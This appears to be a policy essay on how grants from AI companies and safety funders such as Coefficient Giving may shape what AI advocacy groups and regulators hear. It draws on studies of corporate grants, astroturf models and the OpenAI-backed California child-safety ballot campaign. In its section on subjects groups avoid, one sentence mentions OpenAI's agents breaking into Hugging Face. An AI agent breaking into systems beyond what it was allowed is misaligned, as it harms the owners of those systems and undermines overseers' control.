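Horizon places technology policy fellows in government and think tanks. Good Ventures supplied almost all of the roughly $12 million in foundation grants listed for Horizon by Granted AI, a grants database. The database also lists annual revenue of $13.1 million for Horizon, of which the $11.8 million from Good Ventures would be 90%. That percentage can be misleading because nonprofits usually record a grant for several years as income in the first year. Horizon's revenue in 2023 was only $4.35 million, according to Cause IQ.

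Public First Action's figure is out of date, because Anthropic's gifts had doubled by November. If nobody else gave after June, Anthropic's share would have risen to about 40%, and any other gifts would make it lower. Build American AI's one known gift equals about 1% of the cash the group held this year. The group's largest donor might have provided 20% of its funding or nearly all of it.

A group is donor-dependent if losing one funder would threaten its work. A group can get a high share of its money from one donor without being dependent in this sense. Buterin can't take back the money he has already given the Future of Life Institute, so the institute can risk annoying him. A group that needs its main grant renewed every two years is in a weaker position, even if that grant covers only half its budget.

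### Safety funders with stakes in AI companies

Several of the largest safety funders have had money in Anthropic from the start. When the company announced its first big investment round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the others. The bulletin estimates that the center, now called Macroscopic, gave $30 million to AI safety in 2025. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, also appears in the bulletin. So four of the funders that pay people to scrutinize AI companies have or had a direct link to an investment in one of them. Some of these investors may have sold shares since.

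Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson quoted by Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit. It will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Moskovitz's original fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also develops AI.

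Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and Coefficient's main fortune does predate Anthropic. But investment, marriage and former colleagues still tie the two organizations closely together, and Coefficient's grantees should disclose that relationship when they write about Anthropic.

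Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. This applies more to future grants than to existing ones. Good Ventures had $7.9 billion in assets in June 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, long before Anthropic went public, so a fall in Anthropic's share price would not by itself bankrupt Coefficient. But Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the stock's debut price. Many employees also plan to give, though most of their shares are locked up until next spring. If even a small part of this money goes to AI watchdogs, it could exceed all their current funding.

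Some recipients have rules about such money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, refuses corporate money from developers of the most advanced AI and currently also refuses personal gifts from their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from the companies. When Transformer compared these rules in March, the Center for AI Safety and two other nonprofits had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees. Even the stricter rules may leave a gap, because a foundation can hold AI shares without being an AI company. Transformer's main funder, for example, is Coefficient, whose founders invested in Anthropic.

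### The congressional fellows of 2023

Two Politico stories from 2023 drew wide attention in Washington to this kind of funding. In October, Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In December, he reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed other fellows in Senate offices with money from Google, Microsoft and other AI companies.

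In both programs, a respected nonprofit recruited people with technical knowledge, an outside funder helped pay them, and a lawmaker's office got an expert at little or no cost. The fellows took instructions from the office, not from the funder. But the funders decided to pay for experts in AI, and they could choose which recruiting organization to support. Congress has few technical experts of its own, so an office that refused such help might have had nobody who could assess a bill on AI safety testing.

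Since then the programs and their funders have grown, and the basic arrangement that Politico described is no longer unusual. Horizon's listed revenue has roughly tripled since 2023. Open Philanthropy has changed its name, gives away far more, and has backed a similar fellowship in Europe. Anthropic, whose wealth was modest in 2023, now pays for fellows in nonprofits, as Fortune reported in June 2026.

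### Why so few of the people affected pay

Dues from the people a group speaks for would avoid many of these problems, but few groups that work on AI could raise enough money that way. Unions come closest, and two educators' organizations already help to fund the Guardrails Alliance. But in 2024 about 10% of American wage and salary workers belonged to a union, and only about 6% of those in the private sector, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Union members also disagree about AI. Construction unions want the jobs that data centers bring, while actors' and writers' unions are fighting over the use of their members' work as training data. Gage notes that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has not settled on a single position.

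People who use chatbots, or whose children do, are even less organized. The economist Mancur Olson explained why such groups are hard to organize in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A parent gains from a good law on chatbots whether or not she paid the group that lobbied for it, and her $50 would hardly change the outcome, so she has little reason to pay. A company that expects the same law to cost it $100 million has good reason to spend a few million fighting it. Foundations can provide some of the missing money because a rich donor, unlike the parent, can give enough to change the outcome alone.

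The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's grant from Coefficient averages $5.8 million a year. To replace it with membership dues of $50 a year, about 115,000 people would have to join. No group devoted mainly to AI appears to have that many paying members, so most such groups would have to become much smaller if they turned down foundation and company money.

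## How a grant can change what a nonprofit says

Money can change what a legislator hears without changing anyone's mind. Groups that depend on grants often answer the charge of bias by saying that they held their views before anyone paid for them, which is often true but doesn't rule out this kind of influence. It therefore helps to separate the ways a grant might affect what legislators hear.

An AI company might give a grant to a nonprofit that works on children's use of chatbots. The company may have picked the nonprofit because it already preferred parental controls to a ban (selection). The nonprofit may use the money to hire two people and comment on bills it would have ignored before (amplification). Its staff may put off a report on the company's chatbot until after the grant comes up for renewal (self-censorship). Or, if the nonprofit had supported a ban, it may drop that position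 because the company dislikes it (purchase). A foundation's grant can work in all these ways too.

| Route | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The funder picks groups that already agree | The group held the position before it had any contact with the funder |
| Amplification | The group speaks more often | More statements after the grant, with the same positions |
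| Self-censorship | The group avoids subjects that could cost it the grant | Silence about the funder's embarrassments, perhaps ending when the money ends |
| Purchase | The group changes its position for money | A reversal on the same issue soon after a grant, or documents that describe a deal |

A researcher can rarely tell from a single statement which of these happened. They also need the group's earlier record, the date of the grant, and similar groups that got no money for comparison. The dates can still mislead, because a funder may give money when it expects a friendly group to be useful.

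### Corporate grants and comments on federal rules

The best evidence is about companies in general. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, studied the comments that organizations send to US agencies about proposed rules. Agencies generally have to invite these comments and consider them before they finish a rule. The paper matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax returns of foundations tied to large companies. Its sample has 892 firms and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received at least one grant from these foundations and filed at least one comment.

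A bank and a housing charity will sometimes comment on the same rule even if grants have no effect, because both care about mortgages. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each pair of firm and nonprofit with itself. In plain words, their equation is:

*overlap this year = the pair's usual level + the year's usual level + the effect of a recent grant + chance*

Economists call the pair's usual level a firm-grantee fixed effect. Controlling for it removes the effect of anything about the pair that stays the same over time, such as a shared field or outlook. Researchers can then test whether the bank and the charity commented on the same rule more often when the bank had given money in that year or the year before.

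A firm and a nonprofit were more likely to comment on the same rule if the firm had recently given the nonprofit a grant. Across all possible pairs, the two commented on the same rule in 0.175% of years, and a recent grant added 0.133 percentage points, a rise of 76%. The rise was still 46% after the researchers allowed for years in which a particular firm or nonprofit was unusually active. If firms were rewarding friendly nonprofits afterward, grants made in the year after a comment might also predict shared comments, but in the strictest test they did not.

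The 76% is easy to misread because it compares the added overlap with the average for all pairs, most of which had no connection. A rough calculation from the paper's results suggests that pairs with a recent grant overlapped in about 1.3% of years. The grant raised their overlap by only about a tenth over what it would have been otherwise.

The link between grants and shared comments was almost nine times as large before the researchers compared each pair of donor and nonprofit with itself in years with and without a grant. So most of the link reflects lasting features of the pairs, probably in large part because donors choose nonprofits that already agree with them. The comparison may also miss the influence of donors who give every year, because there is no year without a grant to compare.

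### Similar language, and the agencies' replies

Bertrand and colleagues next checked whether the firm's and the nonprofit's comments resembled each other. They measured how similar the word choice was, giving more weight to unusual words. Comments were more similar after a recent grant, by 4.7% of a standard deviation, which is a small difference. The difference was 6.1% when the researchers compared the same pair with and without a recent grant, and 3.2% when they compared pairs within the same agency and the same types of firm and nonprofit. Both of these estimates were imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

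Because two organizations can use the same words and still disagree, the researchers scored how negative each comment was. Recent grants made no consistent difference to how closely nonprofits' scores matched their donors'. This makes it unlikely that nonprofits were taking the money and then opposing their donors in similar language. There is also no sign that grants moved the nonprofits' tone closer to their donors'.

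Agencies publish a discussion of the comments along with each final rule. When a firm's recent grantee had also commented, this discussion was more similar to the firm's own comment, by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters also named the firm 33% more often. The results barely changed when the researchers accounted for the firm's lobbying spending.

These firms got more of the regulators' attention, but an agency can discuss an argument at length and still reject it. Firms may also write better comments on the rules they care about most and ask their grantees for help on the same rules, in which case the firms' extra effort could explain some of the attention.

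### Comments for sale, or help for friends

Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. In the first, "comments-for-sale," nonprofits change what they tell regulators in exchange for money. In the second, "comments facilitation," a firm chooses to fund nonprofits that already share its view of a coming rule, and the money helps them comment.

The researchers doubt that facilitation explains everything. Comments became more alike even within pairs and on narrow subjects, so for facilitation to explain this, a firm would have to time its gifts precisely to when it and the nonprofit agreed. But those are the paper's least certain results, and large firms employ people in Washington who follow the agencies every day, so precise timing is quite possible. The paper shows convincingly that grants and similar comments are correlated, but it is much less clear how often a grant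 changes a nonprofit's position.

Some individual cases suggest that grants change what nonprofits say, and others suggest they don't. The Florida conference of the civil rights organization NAACP offers some of the strongest evidence that they do, though not quite proof. It had received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light, whose donations doubled in 2014 while the utility was asking the state to restrict rooftop solar power. That year the conference filed comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying materials. The conference's director later said it was clear that the group had to support the utilities if it wanted the money.

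The Greenlining Institute, which works for communities of color, is harder to judge. Bank of America gave it $150,000 in 2010, and in 2011 both criticized a proposed rule that would have made lenders keep part of the risk on many mortgages. In *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Marianne Bertrand teaches, the institute said that funders had never influenced its advocacy. It said that when banks' comments resemble its own, this shows it has persuaded the banks. The institute could well have influenced them, and similar wording can't rule that out.

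A grant can mislead a regulator even when it only helps a nonprofit say what it already believes. Suppose 20 nonprofits care about a rule, with ten on each side, and each has a one-in-five chance of finding the time to comment. On average, two will comment in favor and two against. If a firm that opposes the rule pays five of the nonprofits that agree with it, and all five comment, the average becomes six against and two in favor, though nobody has changed their mind. A regulator who doesn't know about the grants can't correct for them. Raymond Fisman, one of the paper's authors, told SSIR, a magazine about nonprofits, to imagine "an entirely well-meaning regulator trying to separate expert advice from bias".

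Chicago Booth describes a study by the political scientist Geoff Lorenz of about 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Bills were more likely to get a committee's attention if their supporters came from many different kinds of groups, and this mattered more than the number of supporters or the money behind them. A company that already has its trade association's support therefore gains more from adding a children's charity than another technology firm. The same would be true of a safety-backed group that recruits a church or a union.

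### Patrons decide which groups exist

Funders can influence which groups get to speak before those groups have said anything, because starting a group takes money. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, Walker (1983) surveyed 564 national membership associations interested in federal policy. Of the citizen groups, which anyone could join regardless of occupation, 89% had received outside money to get started, compared with 34% of groups whose members worked mainly in for-profit business.

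Mancur Olson had argued that people rarely pay for a benefit they will get anyway, which made it hard to explain why citizen groups had become much more common since 1960. Walker argued that group leaders had found patrons, so they didn't have to rely on members. Wealthy individuals took the most risks. Among citizen groups founded after 1945, 68% started with gifts from individuals and 39% with foundation grants. In most cases the patron kept paying after the group was running.

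Patrons therefore influence public debate by deciding which groups get to exist. Build American AI, an offshoot of an industry-backed super PAC, and Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start, are both examples. A cause that appeals to no rich person or foundation may have no organization, and nobody will notice its absence from a hearing. But a patron that helps start a group doesn't necessarily control what it says later. Walker's survey also covered only membership groups that still existed in 1980, so it left out small research institutes like those that now do much of the work on AI policy.

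### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

The best-known case of a foundation redirecting a movement also involves the NAACP and predates the Florida grants by more than 80 years. Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that the left-wing Garland Fund moved the organization away from its campaign against lynching and toward fighting school segregation. She calls this "movement capture", which happens when private funders use their money to shape the agenda of a civil rights group that badly needs funding.

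The Fund began by supporting what the NAACP was already doing. Its founder, Charles Garland, had told the directors not to use grants to control anyone's policy, and in 1922 the Fund helped pay for publicity for a federal anti-lynching bill. But in May 1929 the board stopped taking applications and decided to support only projects that its own members or committees had proposed. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the Fund's only Black director, had recommended in 1924 that work against lynching come first, and school funding was the last of his five proposals. The plan the Fund approved in 1930 offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing, but included no campaign against racial violence.

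As the plan took shape, Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, complained by letter that the NAACP's Walter White was slow to send cost estimates. White replied that if Ernst would say what he wanted, "I will give you what you want". The NAACP had never had a large donor before the Fund, so White could not easily turn down its money. Francis also coded the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence was the leading subject every year until 1931, after which education rose sharply.

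On another reading of this history, the NAACP's leaders chose the subject on which they could get money and win. Francis accepts that groups adapt to survive, but says this explanation leaves out the unequal position of Black leaders who had to ask white donors for money. Francis and the legal historian John Fabian Witt called their published exchange on the question "Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?" (*Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, 2020). Witt's *Ten Arguments in Radical Fund, Part 2* (2025) describes the Fund's relationship with the NAACP as a prime example for people who hold the capture theory.

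The letters are strong evidence for Francis's account of how the 1930 plan came about. They explain less well why the NAACP stayed with education. The Depression ruined the Fund's investments, and by 1934 the NAACP was planning around a budget of $10,000. Yet it pursued school cases for another 20 years, up to the Supreme Court's decision against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Johnson also sat on the committee that drew up the plan, so the NAACP had some voice inside the Fund. And the minutes would probably have mentioned schools more often anyway once the NAACP had hired lawyers to work on school cases.

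The NAACP still opposed lynching and lobbied Congress for a law against it, but the grant affected how it used its time. A funder of AI groups could similarly shift an organization's attention from lost jobs to catastrophic accidents, or from catastrophic accidents to teenagers' use of chatbots. The organization would still mean everything it said, so looking for reversed positions would not reveal the funder's influence.

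### Subjects that groups avoid

Self-censorship is the hardest of the four routes to study because it leaves no document. Bertrand and colleagues could count the comments that nonprofits filed, but not the ones they decided against writing. Self-censorship also requires no instruction from the donor. If a group expects a $500,000 renewal and thinks a critical report would raise the chance of losing it by ten percentage points, the report has an expected cost of $50,000, so the director may publish something else instead.

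Some nonprofits have lost corporate funding after criticizing the donor's industry. The NAACP's St. Louis branch criticized coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch's head later asked the coal company Peabody about a missing grant, the company answered, "We only give money to our friends." The Young Women's Christian Association lost its Philip Morris funding after signing a public letter that criticized tobacco marketing. Both groups spoke out, but their example could lead other grantees to censor themselves.

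Corporate donations may have led the charity Save the Children to stop supporting soda taxes. It had campaigned for them in several states and cities, but stopped in 2010, the year after it received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. The timing is suspicious, but charities drop campaigns for many reasons, and the timing doesn't show whether Save the Children would have continued without the money.

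To study AI groups, researchers could look at events that embarrass a funder. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, some AI nonprofits had grants from the OpenAI Foundation, and others had applied unsuccessfully. If the grantees said less about the breach than similar groups that had been turned down, that would be evidence of self-censorship. Researchers could also check whether safety groups funded by Coefficient Giving criticize Anthropic as readily as they criticize OpenAI for similar conduct. A difference would not prove self-censorship, because some of these groups may sincerely think better of Anthropic.

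### What is known about AI groups

There is little direct evidence that money has changed what AI groups say. There seems to be no published study of AI groups like the one Bertrand and colleagues did of corporate grantees. Most of the reporting shows who paid whom. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), a *Washington Examiner* investigation, traces the backing of organizations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. Such ties justify a closer look, but selection and amplification could fully explain them.

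OpenAI's grants to newsrooms raise the same problem. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls the company the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. He reports that it has given newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, plus some large separate gifts. He asks for caution but doesn't object to how newsrooms are currently using the money. He also discloses that two organizations that distribute OpenAI's grants are occasional clients of his.

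A few cases count against the idea that grants buy silence. For example, PICO California was part of a coalition that challenged OpenAI, and Transformer criticized super PACs on its own funders' side. But an outlet risks less by publishing one critical article than by publishing them for a year, and PICO California's grant is too recent for anyone to know whether it would be renewed.

The results from corporate foundations may not apply to AI groups. The data end in 2016 and exclude companies' direct gifts and executives' gifts, which make up much of the funding for AI groups. Bertrand and colleagues also found hints that nonprofits focused on research or policy, as many AI groups are, responded less to grants, though this result was marginally significant at best.

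A grant seems more likely to change which issues a nonprofit raises than what it thinks about them, and that change would be easy to miss. In October the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, about $300,000 each on average, to explore how AI could help the people they serve (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). In a few years, many of these groups will be able to tell legislators about AI from experience, and their experience will mostly be of using it. A housing charity that had spent the same money on tenants harmed by automated screening would describe those harms to legislators instead, and it would be honest in either case.

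Companies also give staff and software. In *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence*, Varela asks whether nonprofits should accept such gifts, including fellows from Anthropic's Claude Corps. Leaving a donor is much harder for a nonprofit that has rebuilt its daily work around a donated tool than for one that has only spent a grant.

### Refusing money

Some AI groups, including METR and the Tarbell Center, try to protect their independence by refusing donations from AI companies. This stops those companies from buying influence with donations, but foundations can still choose to fund groups whose views they favor. METR also needs companies' cooperation to test models before release, so a company could put pressure on it by withholding access.

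Tofel opposes lists of banned donors. He argues that they make people wonder whether a newsroom can cover those donors fairly, and that they seem to endorse everyone else. This argument is reasonable for a newspaper, which reports on thousands of companies and would need a very long list. It is weaker for a group like METR, whose work concerns a handful of companies. Readers are unlikely to take METR's refusal of money from OpenAI and Anthropic as praise for its other donors.

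### Many donors, or a limit on each

A group can risk offending one of ten equal donors, but not a donor that provides 90% of its budget. Diversified funding therefore protects mainly against self-censorship and purchase. It protects less against selection, because ten technology investors may all like the same kind of group.

A group could make diversification a rule by capping what it takes from any one source, for example at 20% of its budget. American tax law has a mild version of such a cap. To remain a public charity, a group normally has to get a third of its support from the public, and most of a very large gift from one person or private foundation doesn't count toward that third. Money from another public charity usually counts in full, however, so the same gift can qualify if it passes through a regranter first.

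Strict caps on one donor's share of a group's budget would cost AI safety groups a lot of money, because Coefficient Giving supplies nearly three-quarters of the money from the field's largest known funders. If every recipient limited Coefficient to 20% of its budget and other donors gave no more than they do now, the total would fall by about two-thirds. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would need another $23 million a year from other donors to keep its whole Coefficient grant. Longer grants are a cheaper partial substitute, but a group with a five-year grant will start worrying about renewal in the fourth year.

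### Firewalls and member control

An editorial firewall is a rule that funders may not see, commission or change a group's work before publication. Such a rule is meant to prevent what happened at the Global Energy Balance Network, an anti-obesity nonprofit. Around the time that Coca-Cola gave it $1.5 million, the company's chief health and science officer suggested content for its website, advised on its choice of leaders and edited its mission statement. A firewall would forbid all of this, but staff could still be influenced by knowing who pays them.

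Funders can also set limits on themselves. The OpenAI Foundation's grants to the 163 nonprofits are unrestricted, and the recipients may choose any AI tool or none. An unrestricted grant gives a funder less control than paying for a particular report does. But the foundation still decides whether to give again, so a recipient may have the same reasons to be careful about what it says.

No study seems to have tested whether AI groups with any of these policies speak more freely than those without. A fair test would be difficult, because groups that adopt strict rules probably cared more about independence to begin with.

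Member control has a longer but mixed record. The NAACP raised most of its money from members when it accepted the Garland Fund's terms, because it wanted to do more than their dues could pay for. Its Florida conference had members too. But the national office later warned local chapters, in a 2019 white paper, that energy companies would try to use them. A single-issue nonprofit with no parent organization has nobody to send it such a warning. At the media advocacy group GLAAD, the president and six board members resigned after its endorsement of AT&T's proposed merger with T-Mobile made headlines and the public learned that AT&T had been giving GLAAD money.

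## Covert and open sponsorship, with a California example

A regulator who doesn't know that a bank paid a charity can't take the payment into account when reading the charity's comments. *Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show that a company can also keep policymakers uninformed by paying a group openly. A campaign about children and chatbots that OpenAI funded in California in 2026 included both open and covert sponsorship.

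### Why policymakers learn from costly lobbying

The model has three players. A policymaker decides how strictly to regulate a product, and she wants the strictness to match the product's harm. The harm is either high or low, and she thinks the two are equally likely. An interest group knows which it is, but wants somewhat stricter or looser rules than she does. A firm wants the loosest rules it can get, whatever the harm.

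The firm would ask for loose rules in either case, so the policymaker learns nothing from its lobbying. She may learn no more from a group that can lobby for free. Imagine an association of tutors who use chatbots in their lessons. They can tell from their students whether the chatbots are harmful, but they like the product and want looser rules than the policymaker does. If they can write to her for free, they will always say that the harm is low, and she will learn to ignore them.

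Lobbying usually takes staff and money that the tutors could use elsewhere. If chatbots are harmless, strict rules would hurt the tutors for no reason, so they will pay to fight the rules. If chatbots are harmful, the tutors want some regulation themselves, so they have less to gain from a fight and may not lobby. The policymaker can then learn the truth from whether the tutors lobby, even if she can't check anything they say.

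### The example in numbers

Let the harm be 0 or 1, and let the policy be a number too, with 0 meaning no rules and 1 meaning strict ones. The policymaker's loss is the square of the gap between policy and harm. The tutors have a bias of −0.8, which means that their ideal policy is 0.8 below the harm, and lobbying costs them 1. Their loss is:

*(policy − harm + 0.8)², plus 1 if they lobby*

Suppose the policymaker trusts the signal, so that she sets policy at 0 if the tutors lobby and at 1 if they don't. The tutors then face these losses:

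| | They lobby, and policy is 0 | They stay home, and policy is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is 0 | 0.64 + 1 = 1.64 | 3.24 |
| Harm is 1 | 0.04 + 1 = 1.04 | 0.64 |

The tutors lose less by lobbying when the harm is 0 and by not lobbying when it is 1, so the policymaker sets exactly the right policy in both cases. This works only if lobbying costs the tutors between 0.6 and 2.6. If it cost less, they would always lobby, and if it cost more, they never would.

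The example also includes a firm whose costs are twice the square of the policy, so strict rules cost it 2 and no rules cost it nothing. If the firm learns that the harm is 1, it can secretly offer to pay the tutors to lobby anyway. They need only 0.4, the difference between 1.04 and 0.64. The firm spends 0.4 to save 2, and the policymaker, who believes the tutors, leaves a harmful product unregulated.

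She could try to prevent this by investigating some of the groups that lobby her. Lyon and Maxwell assume that an audit always finds a secret payment and that she then sets strict rules. Audits reduce the firm's expected saving and raise the tutors' price, because lobbying achieves nothing if an audit exposes the payment. If she audits half of all groups, the tutors want 0.7 and the firm still expects to save 1, so the deal goes ahead. The price and the expected saving are equal, at about 0.77, when she audits about 62% of groups, and the firm gives up only above that rate. Real legislatures probably investigate a tiny fraction of the groups they hear from.

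If she can't afford that many audits, she will come to expect astroturfing. The tutors then lobby whatever the harm, sometimes for their own reasons and sometimes for the firm's money, so she learns nothing from their presence. Her best choice is a policy of 0.5 unless an audit exposes a payment. The firm still gains from paying when the harm is 1, because its costs fall from 2 to 0.5. But when chatbots are harmless, the tutors tell the truth and still get a policy of 0.5 instead of 0. Past astroturfing has then hurt an honest group, as well as the firm.

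The policymaker loses 0.25 if her policy is always 0.5 away from the harm. If auditing 62% of groups would cost her more than that, she is better off tolerating astroturfing. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that a law requiring firms to disclose these payments would benefit her, because she would learn the truth without paying for audits.

The same arithmetic applies to a funder who always wants strict rules. Suppose such a foundation finds chatbots harmless, and a children's charity with a bias of +0.8 would lobby only if they were harmful. The foundation could secretly pay the charity 0.4 to lobby anyway, and a trusting policymaker would impose strict rules on a harmless product. Lyon and Maxwell write only about companies, but their reasoning does not require the payer to be a company.

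### The bear hug

Lyon and Maxwell call it a "bear hug" when a firm openly pays a group, often one of its opponents, to change how the group lobbies. Their examples include Shell, which gave environmental groups space in its educational materials after protesters stopped it from sinking the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform.

In the children's charity example, the charity lobbies when the harm is 1 and stays silent when it is 0, so the policymaker gets the policy right. This costs the firm 2 half the time and nothing the other half, or 1 on average. Before either of them knows the harm, the firm openly offers the charity a grant to stay out of the debate on chatbots. The policymaker knows about the deal, but the charity will now be silent whatever the harm, so she sets a policy of 0.5. That costs the firm 0.5 instead of an average of 1, so it would pay up to 0.5 for the charity's silence.

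The charity may accept a small grant because it loses an average of 0.25 from less accurate policy but saves an average of 0.5 on lobbying. A charity that doesn't want to look as if a company bribed it into silence could instead take money to lobby every time, which would be just as uninformative. But it would want at least 0.75, which is more than this firm would pay.

A bear hug has limits that a secret payment doesn't. If the firm already knew the harm, it would offer the grant only when the harm was 1, and the policymaker could work out the truth from the offer. The two sides might also cancel the deal later. If the harm turned out to be 0, the firm and the friendly tutors would both want the policymaker to know, but the charity would not. The firm would gain 0.5 if the policymaker learned that chatbots were harmless, while the charity would lose 0.55 because it wants some rules in any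 case. The firm couldn't offer the charity enough to change its mind, so their deal would hold. Bear hugs therefore last best with groups that want stricter rules than the policymaker does.

Requiring disclosure would not stop this, since the payment is already public. Lyon and Maxwell also describe a firm that makes its product safer so that groups have less reason to lobby. The policymaker learns less in that case too, but she is better off than under a bear hug because the worst possible harm is smaller.

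### Where AI politics differs from the model

In the model, the group knows how harmful the product is. Nobody knows with much confidence how harmful AI is, and on some questions the company knows more than its critics do. OpenAI can see how teenagers use ChatGPT, while a children's charity has to rely on surveys, lawsuits and parents' reports. Lyon and Maxwell say that their results would still hold if the group's knowledge were imperfect. That may be right, but a group that knows much less than the firm can tell a policymaker little, even when nobody has paid it.

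The firm in the model always wants looser rules, but AI companies sometimes support stricter ones, as Anthropic does through its gifts to Public First Action. A company may also want a law that is strict about some things and lenient about others. It might accept age checks that it already performs in return for protection against lawsuits. A single number between 0 and 1 can't describe such a bargain, and a policymaker who only asks whether the company wants a "strong" law could miss the protection it would get in return.

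The policymaker also has to know each group's bias. She may know what a union or an old charity usually wants, but a coalition founded two months ago has no record. Lyon and Maxwell consider policymakers who can't tell radical groups from moderate ones and so have to count how many turn up. Suppose a radical group always lobbies for strict rules, while a moderate group lobbies only when the harm is low. One group at the hearing then means high harm, and two mean low harm. If a firm pays the moderate group to come every time, the policymaker always sees two groups and can't infer the harm from the count. Long lists of coalition members encourage this kind of counting.

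Lobbying has become cheaper since 2004, especially now that AI can draft a letter in seconds. In the example, lobbying stops being an informative signal if it costs the tutors less than 0.6, even if no firm pays anyone. Money can also pass through a regranter or a second nonprofit, so an audit may miss a company's payment. The policymaker in the model cares only about getting the policy right, but a real legislator may also worry about what Leading the Future or Public First Action will spend in the next election.

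Lyon and Maxwell prove that such payments can be worthwhile for a company. Neither their proof nor the study of corporate grants and federal comments can establish how common the payments are.

### From a vetoed bill to a joint ballot measure

The California case began with AB 1064, a 2025 bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the State Assembly, to restrict children's use of chatbots. One of its sponsors was Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films and apps for parents and lobbies for children's safety online. Lobbyists for OpenAI and for technology industry groups opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October but signed a separate chatbot bill by State Senator Steve Padilla.

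In California, campaigners who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to the voters. Common Sense Media started an initiative to bring back the protections Newsom had vetoed, and OpenAI responded with its own. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) discussed OpenAI's initiative that December in *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy*.

CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned some kinds of AI systems for children. Each contained a clause allowing only the measure with more "yes" votes to take effect. A parent who voted for both in the hope of more protection could have helped the weaker measure block the stronger one.

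That contest never took place, because on January 9, 2026, the two organizations announced that they would drop their separate measures and support a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. In its announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author and welcomed OpenAI's "full support". The measure would have made companies find out which users were under 18 and give parents controls and alerts. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children, required independent safety audits and left enforcement to the state's attorney general.

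MEXC's *OpenAI backs child safety group's AI ballot fight* reported that OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million to get the measure onto the ballot, and noted that the joint text left out certain provisions. Both sides explained their reasons to KQED. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. Jim Steyer, who founded and runs Common Sense Media, pointed to polls in which large majorities of Californians wanted stronger protections for children.

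Legislators were polite but wary. Bauer-Kahan said she was pleased but added that protecting children was still the legislature's job. Padilla objected to putting the rules into the state constitution, where later legislators would find them hard to change.

Other advocates were angrier. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter against the measure that the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California sent legislators in February. They argued that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer laws. It also defined harm to children so narrowly, as "severe harms", that it would leave out much emotional distress. CITED's director, John Bennett, complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI, although child and consumer advocates had been working together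 until then.

After Common Sense Media met with its critics that month, the campaign put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature. In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative completely. EPIC (2026) said the measure would limit families' ability to sue at a time when at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

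### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

Most public information about the next step comes from an April 1 report in The San Francisco Standard. The fullest retelling is *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), on the blog of Mysterium VPN. That company sells software that people can use to get around age checks, so it has its own reasons to dislike laws that require them. Gizmodo and Futurism also retold the Standard's report, so their agreement with Zukas isn't independent confirmation.

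According to this account, three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee on January 8, the day before OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced their agreement. The committee seems to have begun as a way to pay for the ballot campaign. In February, public affairs firms working for the committee emailed child safety groups and asked them to support the measure. The emails described it as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer, where the law required it.

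The firms wrote to groups again in March, after the campaign had moved to the legislature. This time they asked the groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety". Neither the emails nor the attachments named OpenAI. The Standard called the principles "vague but fairly uncontroversial".

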